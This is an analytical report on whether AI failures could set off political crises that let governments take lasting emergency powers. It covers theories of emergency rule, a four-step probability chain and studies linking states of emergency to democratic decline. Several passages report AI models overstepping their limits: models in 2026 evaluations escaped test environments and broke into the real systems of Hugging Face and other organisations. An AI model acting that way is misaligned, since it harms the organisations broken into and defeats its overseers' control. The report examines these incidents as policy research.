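# Would AI safety failures cause political crises that enable authoritarian responses?

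## The steps from an AI failure to authoritarian rule

Some commentators fear that a serious failure of an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) system could set off a political crisis, and that leaders could use the crisis to take powers that damage democracy. This claim connects AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, with the much older study of how governments behave in emergencies. The two subjects mostly have separate literatures. An essay in the Winter 2025 edition of the magazine New Humanist described the fear in general terms, saying that frightened democracies adopt emergency powers and suspend freedoms, and that the laws remain in place after the fear has passed.

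On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026), the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that models under test had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later a Democrat and a Republican introduced a bill that would let the US Secretary of Homeland Security order the shutdown of a dangerous AI system, as Rep. Ted Lieu's office announced in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The incident drew attention to the bill, but the proposal was already written when the break-in became public. The draft text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July.

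For an AI failure to end in an authoritarian response, four things have to happen in order:

1. People recognise an incident as an AI failure.
2. The incident becomes a political crisis.
3. The government takes exceptional powers.
4. Those powers outlast the threat, or officials turn them on opponents.

### What counts as an AI failure

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes serious harm or comes close to it. There are three kinds. In misuse, a person deliberately uses the system to cause harm, as when a criminal has a model plan an attack on a hospital network. In a malfunction, the system makes an error, as when a model that helps run a power grid misreads its data and cuts off a city's electricity. In a loss of control, the system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop or correct it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI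 Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, defines loss of control as situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the field differently. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, its three categories are malicious use, malfunctions (which include loss of control), and systemic risk, meaning broad harm to society from the spread of the technology. Systemic harm matters, but it tends to build up slowly and may never produce a single event for a government to react to.

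Distinguishing loss of control from ordinary malfunction matters politically because the blame falls in different places for each kind of failure. Misuse has a human culprit, so the obvious response is policing, and perhaps closer monitoring of users. Blame for a malfunction falls on a company and its engineering, and product-safety law already has tools for that. After a loss of control, nobody may have intended the harm and the system may still be running, so the case for an emergency shutdown is strongest. Misuse may be more worrying for civil liberties, since the measures against it fall on people.

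### Where the chain can break

The first step does not happen if nobody notices the AI failure, or if people notice it and blame something else. Both happened in 2026. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models broke into the real systems of three organisations during tests, in cases going back to April. Anthropic found this out only in a July review, and neither of the two victims it had managed to reach had detected anything. Hugging Face did detect its intruder, but when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it described an outside attacker and did not know whose model the attacker was using. For five days, the public account was that someone had misused a model.

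Even when the facts are known, people can dispute whether the AI itself failed. Anthropic judged its own cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the models' training to act as intended. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, made a similar argument about the OpenAI case in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), describing a system "that was directed to do something, and then did it." If people accept that reading, they will blame careless testing, which gives a government little basis for emergency rule.

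A recognised failure must then become a political crisis, a period in which people widely see an event as an urgent threat that normal procedures cannot handle in time. Interest may fade instead. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, told the newsletter ChinaTalk that catastrophic AI risk is unlikely to become a big political issue. Leicht argued that cyber incidents feel abstract to most people, while a loss of control frightening enough to move voters would probably already be a catastrophe. That leaves little room for warning shots, which are incidents short of catastrophe that show the public or the government that a larger danger is real.

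The November 2026 midterm elections suggest that interest in AI has not faded, but they don't resolve Leicht's doubt, which was only about safety failures. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Because the question combined AI with data centers, a voter angry about a nearby construction site would have answered yes, and the poll doesn't measure how many people had a safety failure in mind.

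At the third step, the government takes emergency powers, which are legal powers that let an executive act faster, or with fewer checks, than in normal times. A state of emergency is the formal declaration that activates them. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (2026) reports that in many US states a declaration lets the governor suspend regulatory statutes, restrict movement and commandeer private property, and that the emergency statutes often define a disaster broadly enough to include any man-made event that threatens life or property.

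On 2 December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI is a national emergency. The speech changed no law, because under the National Emergencies Act only the president can formally declare one (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). People disagree about whether such speeches matter anyway. The Cato Institute's *No, Senator Sanders, There's Not an AI National Emergency* warned of a "boy who cried wolf" effect, in which early alarms leave people less ready to respond to a true emergency. Securitization theory suggests the opposite, because it holds that presenting an issue as a threat to survival makes extraordinary measures seem legitimate.

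The usual alternative to exceptional powers is ordinary legislation, or an attempt at it. The shutdown bill itself is an example. On 26 November its sponsor was still trying to pass it in the last weeks of the session, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes a Democratic majority that will have the chance to write AI rules from January, but will face a resistant president and the slow pace of legislating.

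A government could still depart from this ordinary path for two reasons. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, so the decision may fall to whoever is in office at the time. Leicht doubts the second step but is more pessimistic about the third, arguing that a government that has built no capacity to deal with a problem is likely to overreact when the problem first surfaces.

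The fourth step can happen in two ways. In one, the government keeps the power after the threat passes. (The ratchet effect is the claim that government power normally grows in a crisis and does not fully shrink back afterwards.) In the other, officials use the power against journalists, protesters or rival parties, possibly before the emergency ends. Either can contribute to autocratization, a sudden or gradual measurable decline in a country's democratic attributes, such as fair elections and independent courts.

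The sequence stops if the emergency powers lapse or somebody ends them. A 1945 Michigan statute let governors prolong an emergency without limit until the state's highest court struck it down during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2021 Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them. The Cato Institute, which recounts both cases, complains that the corrections came only after governors had used the powers. That is a fair criticism of how the laws were designed, but both states did stop the sequence at its last step.

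Persistence alone does not complete the fourth step, either. A crisis could leave behind an agency that inspects AI laboratories under a statute and answers to the courts, which would enlarge government without necessarily weakening democracy. Getting from an AI failure to a dictatorship also takes more than four steps, because one authoritarian measure does not amount to authoritarian rule. A country can adopt a bad emergency law and go on holding fair elections for decades.

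### Multiplying the steps

Suppose an AI incident has just happened. The numbers below are made up, only to show the arithmetic. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have occurred.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far | Chance that the chain breaks here |
|---|---|---|---|
| People recognise an AI failure | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It becomes a political crisis | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
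| The government takes exceptional powers | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The powers outlast the threat or hit opponents | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Although none of the four probabilities is small, multiplying them gives a small risk: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.02, or one in fifty.

Someone who accepts the first three numbers but has no faith in courts or legislatures might put the last step at 0.8, for a total of 0.08. Someone with great faith in them might say 0.05, for a total of 0.005. Their estimates of the danger differ by a factor of sixteen, even though they agree about AI, public opinion and what governments do in a crisis. They would waste their time arguing about how dangerous AI is. Agreement on the total can also mislead. A person who thinks a crisis is twice as likely (0.8) and lasting abuse half as likely (0.1) also arrives at 0.02, but would want to spend money on quite different safeguards.

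The probability of each of the four steps depends on how severe the incident is, and a disaster with many deaths raises all four. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the product is about 0.19, roughly ten times the first estimate. A single figure for "an AI incident" therefore averages over very different events, and the rare severe ones may account for most of the risk. Incidents also recur. Ten incidents at 0.02 each would give about an 18% chance of at least one authoritarian response if they were independent, but they would not be, because the first crisis changes the laws and the public mood before the second one happens.

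The product also covers only one route to authoritarian rule. A government might mistake an AI failure for a foreign attack, which departs from this chain at the first step, and still take emergency powers. It might also act on fear alone, without any incident, a concern raised in New Humanist.

### Telling a strong response from an authoritarian one

The fourth step needs a test, or else every forceful measure will look like tyranny to its critics and like prudence to its friends. An authoritarian response is a crisis measure that weakens elections, legislatures, courts, the press or civil liberties beyond what the threat requires, or after the threat has passed. Five questions help to identify one:

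- Is the measure lawful, with a basis in powers that existed beforehand or that a legislature has properly granted?
- Is it proportionate to the threat?
- Does it end on a fixed date unless someone renews it?
- Can a court or a legislature review it and overturn it?
- Does it aim at the hazard, or at the government's opponents?

Writers with different worries propose similar criteria. New Humanist calls for law that is "transparent, proportionate and challengeable." The Cato Institute, writing about US governors, wants an objective trigger, a legislative vote within a short period such as 14 days, an expiry date, and a list of the powers that apply to AI incidents.

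In the first of two hypothetical measures, a minister uses an existing statute to order a company to switch off one AI model for 14 days, and a judge reviews the order within that time. The order is drastic because it may cost the company a fortune and disrupt every hospital or bank that relies on the model. It still meets the tests of law, time limit, review and aim, and it also meets the test of proportion if the evidence of danger is good. It would fail if the minister had picked that company because its owner finances the opposition, and a court that sees the evidence has some chance of discovering that motive.

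In the second case, the legislature gives the security services the power to monitor all computer users, in case someone is running a dangerous AI system. The power is lawful, so it passes the first question, but it does badly on the rest. It covers every user in order to find a few, it has no end date, and people can hardly challenge surveillance they don't know about. The security services could also use it just as effectively to watch journalists.

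The second case has some basis in a real proposal. New Humanist recounts that a 2024 report proposed a worldwide system to monitor the computing power behind advanced AI, and that the investor Peter Thiel attacked it as a plan that could end in the monitoring of every keystroke. The magazine grants that this sounds hyperbolic, but adds that the report itself warned of a risk to civil liberties. A defender of monitoring could reply that if a dangerous system had copied itself onto ordinary computers, searching them might be the only way to find it. That would help show that the search was proportionate, but not why the power to search should have no end date or no oversight by a judge.

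Whether a measure is proportionate is the weakest of the five questions, because the answer depends on how large people think the threat is. Someone who expects human extinction can call almost any measure proportionate. New Humanist describes an imagined future panic in which experts dismiss judicial review and expiry clauses as luxuries. By contrast, people can check whether an order has an expiry date even if they disagree completely about the danger.

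Critics will probably object that such checks take time, which an AI emergency may not allow. The Cato Institute replies that its proposed limits would still let a governor act in the first hours, because the legislature votes afterwards. That seems right for a shutdown order, which a government can issue at once and reverse later. It is less convincing for surveillance, because even if a court ended the programme on day 15, officials would still know what they had learned in the first two weeks.

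## Theories of why crises concentrate power

Scholars were debating the last two steps of the chain, in which a government takes exceptional powers and then keeps or misuses them, long before AI became a concern. They disagree about whether a democracy can grant such powers temporarily and then take them back. They also disagree about whose behaviour determines the outcome. Some blame frightened voters, and others blame officials who already wanted the powers.

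### Lending out power

The political scientist Clinton Rossiter argued in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948) that democracies can give their governments emergency powers and take them back afterwards. He starts from the premise that constitutional government suits peaceful conditions and often cannot cope with a great national crisis. In his view, the government must therefore temporarily have more power, and the people fewer rights, to whatever degree the danger requires. Since the only legitimate purpose of this change is to save the state, its constitution and the people's liberties, it must end when the crisis does. The classical model is the Roman dictator, who received power for a limited time to defend the existing constitution.

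Rossiter set eleven conditions for using emergency powers safely. Many concern legality, proportion and a planned end. Others require that the people who will hold the powers neither declare the emergency nor decide when it ends.

Germany's Weimar constitution of 1919 lacked a reliable way to end emergency powers. Article 48 let the president take the measures necessary to restore public safety and suspend seven basic rights, including free expression and freedom of assembly. He had to revoke the measures if parliament demanded it, but he could also dissolve parliament, the body meant to stop him. Hitler's first decrees in 1933 relied on Article 48.

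Even where democracy survived, Rossiter wrote, every constitutional government that used emergency powers underwent "some degree of permanent alteration", always towards a stronger state. William Quirk, who introduced the 2002 edition, added that a government can't meet most of the conditions if the emergency has no end. Quirk was thinking of terrorism, but an AI crisis could easily be open-ended too. A company can switch off the model that caused an incident, but other people will still know how to build one like it, so a year later an official could truthfully say that the danger remains.

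Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who wrote during the Weimar years, doubted that law could constrain emergency power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt*, he argued that legal rules work only in reasonably normal conditions, and that nobody can list in advance every possible emergency or the means each will require. In his view, a constitution can at most name who decides that an emergency exists, but can't guide the decision. He defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception, meaning whoever can in fact suspend the law. In a divided society, making that decision means imposing one group's idea of normal life on everyone else, probably by force.

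Schmitt also distinguished between a commissarial dictator, who defends the existing constitution as the Roman dictator did, and a sovereign dictator, who sets it aside and creates a new one in the name of the people. The distinction matters for the fourth step because a commissarial dictator can become a sovereign one.

Schmitt's conclusion that emergency powers must be unlimited doesn't follow from his premise that emergencies are unpredictable. A legislature that can't foresee an emergency can still decide who may declare one, how long the declaration lasts and which court hears complaints. A 14-day limit, for example, works the same way for a flood as for a runaway AI system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that in many Western democracies nobody seems able to suspend all of the law, and it would be odd to conclude that those countries have no legal order. *Scenes of Emergency*,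 a study of British emergency legislation in 1920, 1964 and 1973, found that the people revising it worried about excessive state power as well as extreme events.

Schmitt sided with the Nazis after 1933 and defended Hitler's killings of political opponents, and scholars still dispute how far his earlier theory led him there. The theory still describes the AI case uncomfortably well, because there are no clear thresholds for treating a loss of control as an emergency, though legislators could set them.

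### Why the power might not come back

The economist Robert Higgs gave the best-known account of the ratchet effect in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). The mechanism has roughly four parts:

1. In a crisis, the public demands that the government do something.
2. The government prefers commands, such as conscription and price controls, to open taxation, because commands hide the cost from voters.
3. The new programmes create agencies, legal precedents and groups that profit from them, and these groups defend the programmes afterwards.
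4. People get used to a larger government and come to regard it as legitimate, so the next crisis starts from a higher level.

"Ratchet" is a slightly misleading name, because Higgs allows for a partial retreat after each crisis. A blogger at Crooked Timber (2010) pointed out that a real ratchet moves one way with moderate effort and can't move the other way without breaking. The blogger called policy ratchets common but knew of no fully satisfactory general analysis of them.

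The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule (2003), in *Accommodating Emergencies*, argued that the theory lacks a mechanism that lets powers grow but stops them from shrinking. They also found its assumptions about people implausible, because voters who know that temporary powers tend to become permanent can consider this before agreeing to them. They suggested that the long growth of executive power has more to do with technology and population than with emergencies, and that individual rights may have been growing too.

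Posner and Vermeule's objection that the ratchet lacks a mechanism seems too strong against Higgs, because the third part of his account supplies one. The groups that benefit from a programme would lose a lot if it ended, while each taxpayer would gain little. But Higgs was mainly explaining the growth of government in economic life, and Posner and Vermeule were writing about constitutional protections. Thousands of recipients will lobby to keep a wartime subsidy, but few people outside the agencies that use it will lobby to keep a power to detain people without trial. So the ratchet could be real for budgets and weak for civil liberties. A surveillance programme with private contractors would have some features of both, because it affects civil liberties but also pays companies that could lobby to keep it.

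The objection that long-term trends explain the growth in state power is harder to answer. In an invented example, a surveillance agency's budget normally grows by 3% a year. A crisis pushes it up by 40%, and five years later it has fallen back to 16% above its pre-crisis level. Five years of ordinary growth would have produced the same 16%, so the increase isn't evidence of a ratchet. Showing a ratchet after an AI incident therefore requires comparing the government's new powers with those it was already on course to have.

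### The case for deferring to the executive

In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), Posner and Vermeule went on to defend the concentration of power itself. The book's opening, as quoted in a review by Fionnuala Ni Aolain, describes what happens in an emergency: "the executive acts, Congress acquiesces, and courts defer." Posner and Vermeule think this is broadly how things should work. They argue that security and liberty trade off against each other, so a sensible government gives up some liberty for security when a threat grows. Because the executive can act faster than judges and knows more about the threat, they think judges should uphold an emergency measure as long as the government has some rational basis for it.

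Vermeule (2008) grants that executives usually gain authority in an emergency, and asks whether they gain more than rational legislators would have given them. On this view, a list of new powers does little to show that an executive gained too much. Vermeule's question is hard to answer for AI, because two rational legislators could want very different laws if one put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and the other at 20%.

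Critics of deference often argue that people panic in emergencies and support bad policies. Posner and Vermeule (2004) replied in *Emergencies and Political Change* that fear is just as likely to make people notice a danger they had been ignoring. They also listed reforms that came out of American emergencies, including the emancipation of slaves in the Civil War and Social Security in the Depression. They argued in *Emergencies and Democratic Failure* that democratic failure is no more likely in emergencies than at other times, and that courts are less able to correct it during emergencies.

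Posner and Vermeule's 2004 article replied to the legal scholar Mark Tushnet's *Issues of Method in Analyzing the Policy Response to Emergencies* (2004), which offered an explanation other than panic. As they describe it, Tushnet argued that an emergency can change policy either by giving people new information about a threat or by loosening the political constraints on officials without changing what anyone knows or wants. In the second case, officials who always cared less about civil liberties than the public did can act on their preferences, and may exploit people's biases to do so.

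Posner and Vermeule answered that politicians also use tricks in normal times, for good purposes and bad, and have no reason to be more cynical in a crisis. This doesn't really answer the objection, because they concede that political tricks might be more effective in an emergency. If so, an official with the same motives as before can do more harm, or more good, which is their point about emancipation. The outcome therefore depends on what the people in office wanted before the incident, and one can often find that out from old bills and speeches.

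The Brennan Center's *Foolish Deference*, another critical review, calls the book's arguments against the ratchet and panic theories cogent but accuses Posner and Vermeule of sleight of hand. Ni Aolain complains that the book is too narrowly American. A country whose elections and courts survived every past emergency may be able to defer to its executive safely, but its record is a poor guide to countries where those institutions are weaker. Even the American record is disputed. Most historians regard the internment of Japanese Americans in the Second World War as a shameful excess, and Quirk, who is sympathetic to emergency power, calls it probably the country's greatest abuse of that power.

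AI also weakens the premise that the executive knows more than anyone else. Anthropic, not a government, discovered the break-ins by Anthropic's models. Judges have less reason to defer to an official who depends on a company for the facts than to a general who has seen the intelligence. The need for speed is still a reason to let the executive act first, but it isn't a reason for a court to defer a month later.

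### Making a threat, and stamping on it

Securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed in *Security* (1998), covers the second and third steps of the chain. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) describes how a securitizing actor, such as a minister, presents something as a threat to the survival of a "referent object" (the thing to be protected, such as a nation or humanity) and asks for extraordinary measures. The attempt succeeds only if an audience accepts the claim, which can happen whether or not the threat is real. By this standard, Senator Sanders's speech was an attempt at securitization.

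Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells applied the theory to 25 American texts about AI from government bodies, technical organisations and the press. They labelled passages using 30 codes and counted how often each pair of codes occurred together. They found two ways of talking about AI as a security matter. Writers using threat language name an adversary and call for urgent, exceptional action, while those using risk language describe diffuse future harms and call for precaution within ordinary regulation. "Regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times and with "threat" only 7 times. "Risk" was about three times as common as "threat" overall, which explains only part of that gap. "Adversary" appeared with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once.

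One study concludes that governments should manage AI as a risk because doing so leads to more cooperative and lasting policy. Its evidence suggests that speakers who use risk language also talk about ordinary rules. It can't show that the language causes the policy, because a department that already wants regulation will naturally talk about risk. The theory that extraordinary measures follow when an audience accepts a claim of threat has a similar weakness. If the measures are the only evidence that the audience accepted the claim, the theory explains every outcome and predicts none. Testing it would require measuring acceptance separately, for example with polls taken before the government acts.

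Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), places more of the blame on governments. CSER's *The 'Stomp Reflex'* (2021) summarises his BBC article as a warning that politicians tend to seek more power in a crisis. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) says disaster research has shown that mass panic is largely a myth, but that elites do panic and also exploit catastrophes. It argues that emergency powers strengthen the people at the top, who use them to reassert their authority and hide what they are doing. Greater fear makes these powers easier to justify, so on this account the threat of human extinction would be the strongest justification for them.

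Their main example is nuclear weapons. In the United States, the possibility of sudden war put the decision to launch in the president's hands alone and justified unprecedented secrecy in the military and intelligence agencies. The example is strong because fear of the technology was enough, without an accident. It is weaker evidence of a reflex, because a missile that arrives in half an hour does limit how many people can take part in a decision, and a defender of the arrangement would call it a considered response to that fact. The secrecy is harder to defend in this way. Statistical work gives the theory some support. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, think the most plausible explanation of their results is that governments use natural disasters as a pretext for gaining power. But a reflex should occur nearly every time, and governments often respond to a disaster by holding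 an inquiry or doing nothing.

### Change without a direction

A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that moves an issue up the political agenda. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes politics as three mostly separate streams: problems that people notice, solutions that specialists have already worked out, and the political mood. When the three come together, a "policy window" opens for a short time, and people with a proposal ready try to get it adopted. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) found that much of what follows a focusing event depends on whether organised groups exist to make use of it. After some disasters, nobody is ready to argue for change, and attention fades.

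The theory predicts that the response to a crisis will resemble something drafted earlier, and the AI shutdown bill of July 2026 fits this well. It doesn't imply that power will concentrate, because the proposal that passes could be a surveillance law, a licensing scheme or a new right to sue AI companies. The theory also makes Tushnet's worry more concrete, because a reader can check which existing proposals would be dangerous if a frightened legislature passed them in a week.

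### Fear of AI as a source of power

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes the most discussed argument for extreme measures. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb in a kitchen, for example, a few people among billions would want to use one, and ordinary police, who mostly act after a crime, would not catch all of them in time. Bostrom argues that to survive, a society would need to stop nearly every attempt, which could mean watching everyone. It would also need some form of global governance, since a single country that refused to take these measures could ruin the rest.

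Bostrom describes a surveillance system in which every citizen would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. State employees, helped by AI, would watch for signs of danger and send in drones or police. Bostrom notes that in some scenarios the system would have to exist before the dangerous technology did, and acknowledges that it could help despots stay in power.

Cremer and Kemp argue that mass surveillance intended to prevent catastrophe is likely to create the dystopia it is supposed to prevent. They object that the recommendations for it rest on thought experiments, that there is little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States, and that the surveillance would be run by the organisations most likely to build catastrophic technology (armed forces, huge technology firms and powerful states). They also criticise the arithmetic behind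 much thinking about extinction. A low estimate of the number of people who could still live on Earth in the future is 10<sup>16</sup>. If every possible life counts equally, a policy that cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth 10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>−6</sup> = 10<sup>10</sup>, or ten billion, lives, which is more than the number of people now alive. Someone who accepts this calculation can justify almost any emergency power if it reduces the risk of extinction even very slightly.

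Cremer and Kemp would prefer to stop dangerous technologies from being developed and to let citizens' assemblies decide which risks to take. They point to the 1976 convention against hostile weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research in that field. But a ban also needs enforcement, which may require surveillance. How much surveillance depends on how many people could build the technology. If a catastrophic AI system needs one of a few dozen enormous data centers, inspectors can watch those and leave everyone else alone. If it runs on an ordinary computer, enforcing a ban could require surveillance much like that in Bostrom's scheme.

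Peter Thiel gives a related warning from the opposite political side. In lectures on the Antichrist in 2025, he argued that a tyrant could win global power by talking constantly about catastrophe, including from AI, and promising safety from it. New Humanist notes that Thiel has invested in AI companies, including Palantir and OpenAI, and would be expected to oppose regulation. His financial interest is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

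*AGI: the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance* (2025) challenges the fear of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match human reasoning in most areas. If AGI is an illusion, any emergency power a government takes against it is excessive. But that argument would do little to rule out emergency powers after an incident like those of 2026, in which models broke into the systems of real organisations. A government can respond to such a break-in without any opinion on AGI.

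The best reply to all these warnings is Anton Leicht's point that an unprepared government is likely to overreact. An official with no inspectors, no agreed thresholds and no power to shut down just one model can only do nothing or do something crude. New Humanist warns mostly about overreaction, but also about laws that do too little. It reports that industry lobbying helped defeat a 2024 Californian AI safety bill that four in five Americans supported, and warns that frustration could lead to violence if the law keeps failing.

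The reply is convincing only for some kinds of preparation. Bostrom's surveillance system would also count as preparation, but building it in advance would hardly make a state less likely to abuse it. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that basic rights suffer more where it is easier to declare a state of emergency. Training inspectors and defining a narrow shutdown power probably make a crude reaction less likely, but giving the executive broad standby powers may make one more likely.

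### What each theory predicts after an AI incident

| Theory | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rossiter's temporary dictatorship | Strong powers, then a nearly full return wherever somebody other than the executive can end them | The powers last even though the legislature was free to end them |
| Schmitt's exception | In a severe crisis, the executive decides alone what the emergency is and goes beyond the statutes | Officials keep to existing law and obey the courts throughout a severe crisis |
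| Higgs's ratchet | A partial retreat that leaves powers and budgets above their earlier trend | Powers and budgets go back to the trend |
| Posner and Vermeule's deference | Courts defer at first, and powers grow and shrink with the threat | Large powers follow a small threat, or outlast it |
| Securitization | Extraordinary measures follow when an audience accepts that survival is at stake, whatever the actual harm | Extraordinary measures come without that acceptance, or acceptance leads only to ordinary rules |
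| Stomp reflex | Officials restrict the public and increase secrecy even if the public is calm | Measures fall mainly on AI companies, and disclosure increases |
| Focusing events | Attention jumps, and proposals drafted earlier advance if organised groups support them | The response has no connection with earlier proposals or organised groups |

Observers will learn very little from the first week after an incident, since almost all of these theories are compatible with a quick order to shut down a model. Rossiter and Higgs disagree about what remains of the response after a year or two. Distinguishing Posner and Vermeule's theory from Kemp's requires looking at whom the measures restrict and whether they are proportionate to the danger, although people who disagree about the danger will also disagree about proportionality. Testing Tushnet's explanation requires searching the archives for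 what officials were asking for before the incident.

An incident that produces no reaction counts against the idea of a stomp reflex if the public was frightened and officials had powers they could have used. It is not evidence for or against Schmitt's or Higgs's theories, which explain what happens once a crisis has begun.

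## Statistical studies of emergencies and democratic decline

Researchers can test parts of these theories with data from many countries and years. Their studies cover the last two steps of the chain, because they start from governments that have declared an emergency or have the legal power to declare one. The data mostly omit crises that governments handled by ordinary means.

### Sixty democracies since 1974

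In *When Democracy has a Fever*, Lührmann and Rooney (2019) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency than without one. They say nobody had tested this relationship before.

Their measure of decline comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a University of Gothenburg project that surveys more than 3,000 country experts about democratic institutions. Their summary for general readers, *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019), counts 54 cases in which the experts' ratings show that a democracy eroded substantially or broke down. A few were sudden, such as military coups. In most, an elected leader gradually undermined the constraints on the government, so the decline has no single date. Lührmann and Lindberg had already worked on how to measure such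 declines as "autocratization episodes" in *Keeping the Democratic Façade* (2018).

Lührmann and Rooney combined these ratings with two sources of data on declared states of emergency. Poverty or inequality might make a country more prone to both emergencies and democratic decline, so the two would occur together even if neither caused the other. Their model therefore adjusts for economic development, inequality and other factors that can affect democracies.

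A year later, the second edition of *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney 2020) raised the estimate from 59% to 75%. Lührmann and Rooney marked this edition as forthcoming in *Comparative Politics*, so 75% is the better figure to use. Neither edition's abstract explains the change. Both describe 60 democracies over the same 43 years, so Lührmann and Rooney presumably changed how they coded the cases or built the model. If such choices can change the estimate this much, its direction is more reliable than its exact size.

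Good Authority also reports that 86% of democracies collapsed when a state of emergency coincided with a significant decline. This figure leaves out every emergency in which democracy held up, so it isn't the chance that an emergency destroys a democracy. The article also doesn't give the collapse rate for declines without an emergency, so the figure doesn't show that emergencies make a decline more likely to end in collapse.

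### How large a risk 75% is

"75% more likely" is a relative risk, so its importance depends on the risk without an emergency. If a democracy with no emergency had a 2% chance of starting to erode in any given year, the chance under an emergency would be 3.5%. Out of 200 democracies that each spent a year under an emergency, seven would start to erode instead of four.

The 2% is an assumption, but it's probably about the right size. Sixty democracies over 43 years make at most 2,580 country-years, and 54 declines in 2,580 country-years is about 2%. The true rate could be higher, since some of the countries were not democracies for the whole period. Different assumptions give quite different results:

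| Assumed yearly risk without an emergency | Risk with an emergency, using 59% | Risk with an emergency, using 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| 5% | 8.0% | 8.8% |

The risk estimate depends much more on the country than on which of the two editions is used. A fragile democracy without an emergency is at higher risk (5%) than an average democracy with one (3.5%).

The cumulative risk also grows the longer an emergency lasts. If the yearly risks stay the same and the years are independent, the risk over five years is 1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup>, or about 9.6%, without an emergency and 1 − 0.965<sup>5</sup>, or about 16.3%, under one. This is one reason to worry about an AI emergency with no clear end.

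The made-up example at the start of the report put the chance of the fourth step at 20%, far above 3.5%. The two numbers are compatible because a case counts toward the 3.5% only if V-Dem's experts see a substantial decline in a country's democracy as a whole, while a single surveillance law that outlasts the threat completes the fourth step.

### Leaders who were going to do it anyway

Even if 75% is exactly right, it doesn't follow that declaring an emergency causes democratic decline. Leaders who already intend to weaken democracy have more reason than others to declare emergencies. Because of this selection problem, some of the declines under emergencies would have happened anyway, and the correlation overstates the effect of the declaration.

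An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. It covers 10,000 years of democratic government, 9,000 under ordinary leaders and 1,000 under power-seekers, who want to escape the limits on their power. Democracy declines in 1% of the ordinary leaders' years and 10% of the power-seekers' years, whether or not an emergency is in force, so declaring one has no effect. But ordinary leaders have an emergency in force 20% of the time, and power-seekers 40%.

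| | Years with an emergency | Declines in those years | Years without an emergency | Declines in those years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary leaders | 1,800 | 18 | 7,200 | 72 |
| Power-seeking leaders | 400 | 40 | 600 | 60 |
| All leaders | 2,200 | 58 | 7,800 | 132 |

Democracy declines in 58 of the 2,200 emergency years (2.6%) and in 132 of the 7,800 other years (1.7%). A researcher who saw only the bottom row would conclude that decline is 56% more likely under an emergency. That figure is close to the 2019 estimate, even though the emergencies had no effect on decline.

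Adjusting for development and inequality would not remove this distortion, because two equally rich and equally unequal countries can have leaders with very different intentions. Lührmann and Rooney recognized this difficulty in 2019, when they compared a state of emergency to a fever, a possible symptom of a seriously ill democracy that may also speed up its decay. The title of the 2020 edition no longer mentions a fever, but they still write only that emergencies bypass democratic processes in ways that "might inspire democratic decline."

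A coup attempt or an insurgency can damage a democracy directly and also lead the government to declare an emergency, so the crisis itself may be a cause of the decline. Emergencies also complicate measurement because they restrict rights by design. An expert who rates a country while its government is banning assemblies should mark it down, even if the ban ends a few months later. Part of the measured erosion could therefore be the emergency restrictions themselves. Given the 86% collapse rate, temporary restrictions probably don't explain most of it.

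The correlation makes emergency declarations a useful warning sign of democratic decline, whether they cause it or are a symptom of it. But the right precautions against an AI crisis depend on which is true. Stricter rules for declaring an emergency would help if the declarations cause the decline. If the leader's intentions cause it, a determined leader may find another way to weaken democracy, and it matters more who is in office when the AI fails.

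### What emergency constitutions allow

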